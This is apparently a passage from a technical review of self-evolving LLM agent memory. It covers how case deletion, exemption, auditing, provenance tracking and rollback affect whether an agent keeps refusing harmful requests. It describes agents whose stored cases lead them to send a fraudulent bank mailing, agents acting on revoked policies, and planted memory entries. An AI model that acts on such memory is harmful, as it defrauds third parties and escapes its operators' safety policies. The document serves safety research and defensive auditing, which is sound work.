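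The measure of help also rewards agreement between answers even when all of them are harmful. An agent that sends the fraudulent bank mailing in every attempt is perfectly consistent. If a newsletter case led a model that sometimes refused this request to comply every time, the system would count that as an improvement. A developer could instead use a score that rewards correct refusals, but the measure of closeness to recent requests would still need a correction for how much harm a rare request could do.

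### Exempting refusal cases

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that any memory that chooses what to keep by task performance will gradually lose its safety-relevant records. Their example is the note "do not execute user-provided code without sandboxing" (isolating it from the rest of the computer). The note is irrelevant to most requests, so it scores low, and once it is deleted the agent has no record that the constraint existed. They did not test this argument, but the worked examples for Minton's formula, the periodic rule and expiry by age are all consistent with it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists as an open question how to guarantee that safety-critical records survive.

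The simplest answer is to exempt refusal cases from automatic deletion. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) provides some support for this. It tested what happens when a system deletes facts it has labelled as out of date. Deletion raised accuracy by about 19 to 23 percentage points with perfect labels, but lowered it by about 18 with the least reliable ones. Wrongly deleting a needed fact did significantly more damage than wrongly keeping an old one, and Vinayaka recommends keeping everything unless a developer has measured how often the system deletes something it needs. Wrongly deleting a refusal case could result in fraud.

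Exempting all refusals from deletion would eventually leave no room for execution cases. The agent in the earlier example stored 190 refusals for every 10,000 requests. If its memory holds 500 cases, protected refusals would fill it after about 26,000 requests. In the experiments of *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, storing refusals reduced success on harmless tasks long before the refusals could have filled the memory.

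A limit within the exempt group would prevent this. If the charity kept three refusal cases for each of ten kinds of harmful request, those cases would take up 30 of the 500 places. It could choose the three of each kind by condensing, so that near-copies of one bank scam don't push out the only refusal about a fake tax notice.

The content of the protected cases also affects how often the agent refuses harmless requests. *Membrane* (2026) describes a safety memory whose entries include criteria for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It wrongly refused 6.3% of the harmless requests in AgentHarm, compared with 20.5% without the criteria. Exempting a case from deletion but letting another process condense it to "declined a bulk mailing" could therefore be worse than deleting it.

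Exempt cases can also be wrong or go out of date. If the charity signs an agreement with a bank, an old refusal might lead the agent to decline legitimate joint mailings for years. Exemption should therefore stop only automatic deletion, and a person should still review the cases from time to time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* suggests a probation period, in which new memories stay in a temporary store until they pass checks. That would give someone time to confirm that a refusal was right before it became permanent.

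### Which policies researchers have tested on refusals

None of these deletion experiments measured refusals. The middle column of the table is a prediction from each rule, not a result.

| Policy | Likely effect on a rare refusal case | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Minton's utility formula | Deletes it | Efficiency and competence |
| Footprint deletion | Keeps it if declining counts as a solution | Competence |
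| Condensing | Keeps it if its label is "declined" | Memory size and effort to adapt cases |
| Periodic rule | Usually deletes it | Task accuracy |
| History rule | Depends on how the evaluator scores refusals | Task accuracy |
| Score for age and use | Deletes it within about a year | Answers about past conversations |
| Net value | Probably deletes it | Task accuracy and planted entries |
| Exemption | Keeps it | Nothing yet |

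The closest evidence is the comparison in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* between memories with and without refusals. It suggests that losing refusal cases would raise the attack success rate again, but the agents in that study never deleted anything. The study also didn't test whether removing execution cases from a large memory would bring refusals back.

One experiment could test both. Researchers would copy one large memory of execution and refusal cases, cut each copy to the same size with a different policy, and run the same harmful and harmless probes on an agent with each copy and on an agent with no memory. One of the policies should be random deletion, because it did better than Minton's formula on house prices. A policy that can't beat random deletion on refusals isn't worth the extra work.

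## Auditing and repairing a memory in use

An operator can tell whether an agent still refuses harmful requests only by testing it with its current memory, because good rules for storing, retrieving and deleting cases don't guarantee that it will. The operator also needs a plan for what to do when the agent refuses fewer of them.

### The audit, step by step

The charity's operator could run an audit like this.

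1. Save a dated snapshot of the memory, along with the model version, system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieval settings.
2. Put the harmful and harmless probes to the agent. The agent can't write to the snapshot, and it works with simulated tools, so no fraudulent mailing goes out.
3. Compare the results with the no-memory baseline and with the last snapshot that passed.
4. Act if refusals have fallen by more than a limit chosen before the test.
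5. Find the cases responsible.
6. Repair those cases or go back to an earlier snapshot.
7. Test again before putting the memory back into use.

The web and household agents lost much of their safety early, so the first audit should come after about 20 tasks. Later audits can be further apart, with an extra one whenever the model or tools change.

The two comparisons in step 3 catch different problems. Suppose the limit is 3 percentage points and the refusal rate falls by one point a month. The agent would pass every monthly comparison with the last accepted snapshot, although it would lose 12 points in a year. Comparison with the baseline would reveal the problem in the fourth month. Comparison with the last accepted snapshot helps with a sudden fall, because it narrows the search to recent changes.

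The operator should run the baseline, the agent without memory, more than once. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, ran such an agent three times on each task and took the majority result. In three further runs, still without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. Existing memory systems had similar or higher failure rates on those tasks. Without the extra runs, the researchers might have blamed memory for failures that were mostly due to chance.

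Chance also affects the choice of limit. If each audit has a 5% false alarm rate, twelve monthly audits have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Confirming each alarm with a second test on new probes lowers this to about 3%. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in refusals, both will detect it only 64% of the time. The operator could add a short list of especially harmful requests and act whenever the agent repeatedly carries out any of them.

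### Finding the cases responsible

In the charity's invented test, the agent with memory complied with 14 harmful requests that it had declined without memory. To find the cause, the operator can remove groups of cases from a copy of the memory and repeat those 14 requests.

Suppose one of 1,000 cases in memory is eroding the agent's refusals. The operator removes half of them. If refusals return, the harmful case is among the 500 removed, and if they don't, it is among the other 500. The operator then tests again with all the ruled-out cases and half of the remaining 500 in memory. After ten rounds of halving, only the harmful case is left.

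Each round needs repeated runs because the agent's answers vary. If the agent declines these probes 70% of the time with the culprit in memory and 95% of the time without it, running each of the 14 probes five times should give about 49 refusals out of 70 with the culprit and 66 or 67 without it. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large. All ten rounds take 700 runs. Using fewer is risky, because if each round is right only 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

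A log of the cases the agent retrieved for each probe can shorten the search. But when the operator removes a retrieved case, the next most similar one takes its place, which can make the search fail.

Suppose the cause is the charity's forty newsletters, and any three of them have the same effect. About twenty newsletters remain whichever half of the memory the operator removes, so the agent still retrieves three and refusals stay low. In every round, the operator concludes that the responsible case is among the suspected cases still in memory, and ends up with an arbitrary case whose deletion changes nothing.

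Removing each half separately in the first round would reveal this problem. If neither removal restores refusals but emptying the memory does, no single case is responsible.

The effect could also be the sum of many small effects. If 50 cases each lower the refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points, together they lower it by five points. But detecting the effect of one case would take about 750,000 probes in each condition, by the earlier formula for separate probes.

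In these situations, it makes more sense to remove one kind of case at a time, such as all the newsletters. As a control, the operator can remove forty random cases of other kinds. If refusals return only when the newsletters are gone, the operator knows to thin out or rewrite them.

Harmful effects are probably often spread across many memories. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, agents became less safe with memories built only from harmless tasks, and many of their lessons gave similar general advice. Nobody has removed those lessons in groups to confirm that they act together. A single memory can also change behaviour, as one note about not asking for confirmation did in *The Memory Trap*.

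Reading cases one by one has the same weakness as the halving search, because each newsletter is harmless by itself. Even for single notes, breadth ratings didn't reliably predict unsafe actions.

### How often a stored item is to blame

Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures by an agent with memory, each on a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and chose a cause of the failure.

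| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong item | 70 | 20% |
| It applied a sound item outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| It misread or misused a sound item | 45 | 13% |
| It followed a sound item but overlooked a better one | 28 | 8% |
| The judge found no link to memory | 171 | 48% |

The agent had followed a stored item in 52% of the failures, but the item was wrong in only 20% of all failures, so even a perfect filter for wrong items would have prevented only about a fifth of them. With Agent Workflow Memory, only two of 68 failures came from a wrong item, while 24 came from a sound item that the agent misused or applied outside its scope, as in the newsletter problem.

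These were ordinary task failures, so the proportions may differ for lost refusals. Wrong items may also be more common in real use, because the researchers told each memory system whether a run had truly succeeded instead of having a judge decide. The judge could miss any influence that the agent's reasoning didn't mention, and some of the 171 unexplained failures were probably due to chance.

*MemoSync* (2026) describes a tool that reviews memory use after each run of a coding agent. It reports whether each memory in the prompt was violated, shaped what the agent did, didn't apply, or had no visible effect. The tool reviews the exchange in a separate branch of the conversation, so it can find violations the agent didn't mention. These reports could suggest which cases to remove first, but they can't replace the removal test, because a newsletter case could make the agent more willing to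 act even if the tool reports no visible effect.

### Provenance in case-based reasoning

A bad case may already have influenced later ones by the time anyone finds it. In *Case Provenance* (2007), Leake and Whitehead proposed that case-based systems record each case's origin and the cases it was derived from. They noted that feedback often arrives late or not at all. One help desk heard back from fewer than 8% of its users.

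They illustrate the danger with a system that decides on $20,000 loans by copying the decision for the most similar applicant. It starts with two cases, a refusal for someone earning $40,000 and an approval for someone earning $125,000. If the next applicants earn $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, in that order, the system refuses all three, because each is closest to the previous refusal. If they apply in the reverse order, the system approves the applicants earning $100,000 and $80,000. Provenance would show that these decisions rest on a chain of unconfirmed cases.

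They tested the idea on programs that estimated house prices and the ages of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Each program held 100 cases and stored every new estimate as a case. After each problem, a simulated expert corrected one random case. Also recalculating the cases derived from the corrected one made the average error 12% to 17% lower than correcting that case alone. Passing corrections on to derived cases worked better than passing them back to the cases from which the corrected one was derived.

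Provenance also helped identify which cases the expert should check. Correcting the case separated from a known correct answer by the most adaptations left less error than correcting random cases did, by 75% for abalone and 82% for houses.

A year later, Leake and Dial passed corrections in both directions (*Using Case Provenance to Propagate Feedback to Cases and Adaptations*). This gave lower error than either direction alone on both datasets, and it helped most when the initial case base was poor. They also traced errors to the rules for adapting old solutions. On 333 house listings with 272 automatically generated rules, accuracy improved more when they removed the most-blamed rules than when they removed rules at random.

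The prompt that condenses an agent's runs into lessons acts much like an adaptation rule. If one of its instructions, such as to remove names, produces many overbroad lessons, deleting them wouldn't prevent new ones unless the instruction was also changed.

The other results apply less directly to agents. The programs could recalculate a number from a corrected case, but an agent would need a model to rewrite a lesson. Distance from a confirmed case is also a poor guide to the newsletter problem, because errors accumulate when a program derives one price from another, while the fortieth newsletter is as correct as the first.

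### Linking lessons to their evidence

Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, lets the agent itself check where a lesson came from. It links each lesson to a summary of the run that produced it and to the full record of that run. The prompt instructs the agent to open these when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run, or conflicts with another lesson, and also when an action fails.

Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the links reduced failures from 6.5% to 4.5%. They also reduced failures traced to wrong or out-of-scope items from 26 to 13. With the links, each task cost 17% more than with the lessons alone.

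Lee and colleagues attribute these gains to the evidence, but the prompt also encouraged the agent to question its lessons. In the simulated text worlds, the agent with links did better even in runs where it never opened a record, and it reported using fewer lessons in those runs. Some of the gain may therefore come from the instruction to question lessons.

The system wasn't tested on refusals. The record of a newsletter job would show that the charity was writing to its own members in its own name, which is what the agent needs to know before sending the bank mailing. But the agent would have little reason to open that record. The newsletter lesson is detailed, comes from a successful run and is consistent with the other 39, and nothing fails when the fraudulent mailing goes out. A developer would need to add another trigger, such as checking the source run before any action the agent can't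 undo.

### Removing what came from a deleted case

If the agent has condensed its newsletters into a general rule to use whatever sender name the user gives, deleting the newsletters would leave the rule in place. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues point out that a repair has to work everywhere the bad influence could reappear, whereas one success is enough to demonstrate an attack. They found little research on repairing items derived from bad ones.

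*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for repairing memory after someone has identified the faulty memories. The method follows recorded links from these to the claims, actions and new memories that depended on them, and keeps anything with independent support. It then deletes the faulty memories, sets aside some of the new memories without such support, and repeats only the steps needed for a corrected answer.

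In 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer service, this method corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for repair by a language model acting as judge. It kept every harmless memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But the failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the judge.

Two of the method's conditions would limit its use for the charity. The method sets aside a derived memory only if that memory repeats a specific fact from the faulty one, such as a number or date, and the sender rule contains no such fact. The method also keeps a derived memory that has another trusted source, so if the operator marked one newsletter as faulty, the other 39 would still support the sender rule.

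Existing memory systems do even less of this work automatically. In *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, Orogat (2026) explains that Zep, which stores facts as a network, invalidates one connection at a time, so changing a project's deadline doesn't trigger a check of the related meetings. Orogat proposes that a change to one item should trigger a check of everything that depends on it, and that editing or forgetting should preserve the record of where anything the agent can still retrieve came from.

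The system has to record each case's provenance when it writes the case to memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that found only 88 works on auditing, concludes that audit and rollback both fail without this record. An operator can still inspect the memory's current contents, but can only guess which case led to a past action.

### What current memory products do with revoked records

An operator who revokes a case needs to know that the agent will stop seeing it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this on five major memory systems. Most of its nine scenarios paired an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, with a new one that prohibited it. The researchers entered the change either directly, in the system's own format, or as ordinary text that the system had to interpret.

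| System | Change entered directly | Change entered as ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Marks the old policy as revoked but still returns it | Marks it in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Zep | Doesn't allow this | Marks it in 6 of 9 scenarios, but hides the mark from the application |
| mem0 | Marks it as expired and withholds it by default | Keeps both policies without a mark |
| langmem | Deletes it | Keeps both policies without a mark |
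| cognee | Deletes it | Keeps both policies without a mark |

When Graphiti returned the old policy, it ranked that policy above the new one. After the researchers changed one retrieval setting, mem0 did the same. Agents using these two configurations took the unsafe action in 43.1% of trials. Filtering out revoked records before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero in 1,620 trials. A prompt to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text didn't show which policy was outdated.

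Old permissions had little effect on some plainly harmful actions. Agents never deleted audit logs, and they skipped a required identity check in 0.6% of trials. The prompts in those scenarios also contained a rule against the action, but Shen and colleagues attribute the low rates to refusals learned in training. Failed revocation may therefore weaken local rules more than trained refusals, as compaction did.

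Memory systems don't always work as their makers describe. According to the paper that introduced it, mem0 deletes a contradicted memory, but Shen and colleagues found that it kept the old one. The langmem documentation describes a manager that updates or removes outdated memories, but the manager did so in only some scenarios. An operator should test revocation by revoking a case and then making a request that would normally retrieve it.

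Some tools make inspection and editing easier. *MemoSync* lets developers group memories by scope, view them as text files, review suggested changes and make a memory mandatory for the next run. To allow rollback, the operator should keep snapshots outside the memory product, because a product that deletes old records leaves nothing to restore. If the agent keeps its memory in plain text files, as on OpenClaw, ordinary version control software can keep these snapshots.

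### Repairing or rolling back

Rolling back to the last accepted snapshot is the quickest response because the operator doesn't need to know which cases weakened the agent's refusals. The agent loses any useful experience it has gained since then, and it may learn the same bad lessons again if the storage rules stay the same. Rollback also can't recall an email the agent has already sent. If refusals weakened mostly in the first few dozen tasks, the only snapshot that leaves them intact may be an empty one.

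Repair keeps more of the agent's experience. The charity could remove some of the newsletter cases, add the missing condition about who owns the sender name, and rebuild any rules that came from the old versions. Until the new memory passes its tests, the agent could handle bulk mailings without memory.

The final test should use new probes, because the agent lost some of the original 14 refusals by chance and a few would return even without repairs. If the agent with the unrepaired memory declines those 14 probes half the time, about seven refusals will seem to recover. Testing the unrepaired snapshot alongside the repaired one would show how much of the recovery comes from the repair.

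The harmless probes will show whether the repair has caused over-refusal. The operator should then test again after a few dozen more tasks, since the agent may derive the same lesson from new work.

### What an audit costs, and what it can miss

Running 200 harmful and 200 harmless probes three times each, with and without memory, takes 2,400 runs. Retesting the last accepted snapshot adds 1,200, and a ten-round search adds 700. A final test of the repaired and unrepaired memories on new probes adds another 2,400, for a total of 6,700. At two minutes per run, that is about 220 hours of computing time, though many can run in parallel. People also need to check the verdicts that changed.

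A small charity probably couldn't do this every month. With 40 harmful probes, it would need far fewer runs, but even if every changed outcome was a lost refusal, the paired test would need at least six changes to reach the 5% level. The charity would therefore miss any fall smaller than 15 percentage points.

A larger audit can also miss failures. An agent that declines all 200 harmful probes might still carry out up to about 1.5% of similar requests (the 95% upper confidence limit). The result doesn't cover kinds of request that the probes leave out.

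An audit also tests the memory only as it is that day. A single new case could change the agent's behaviour the next day, as may have happened to the customer service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated. A monitor that checks cases as the agent retrieves them could cover the time between audits, though the monitor that Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested raised many false alarms.
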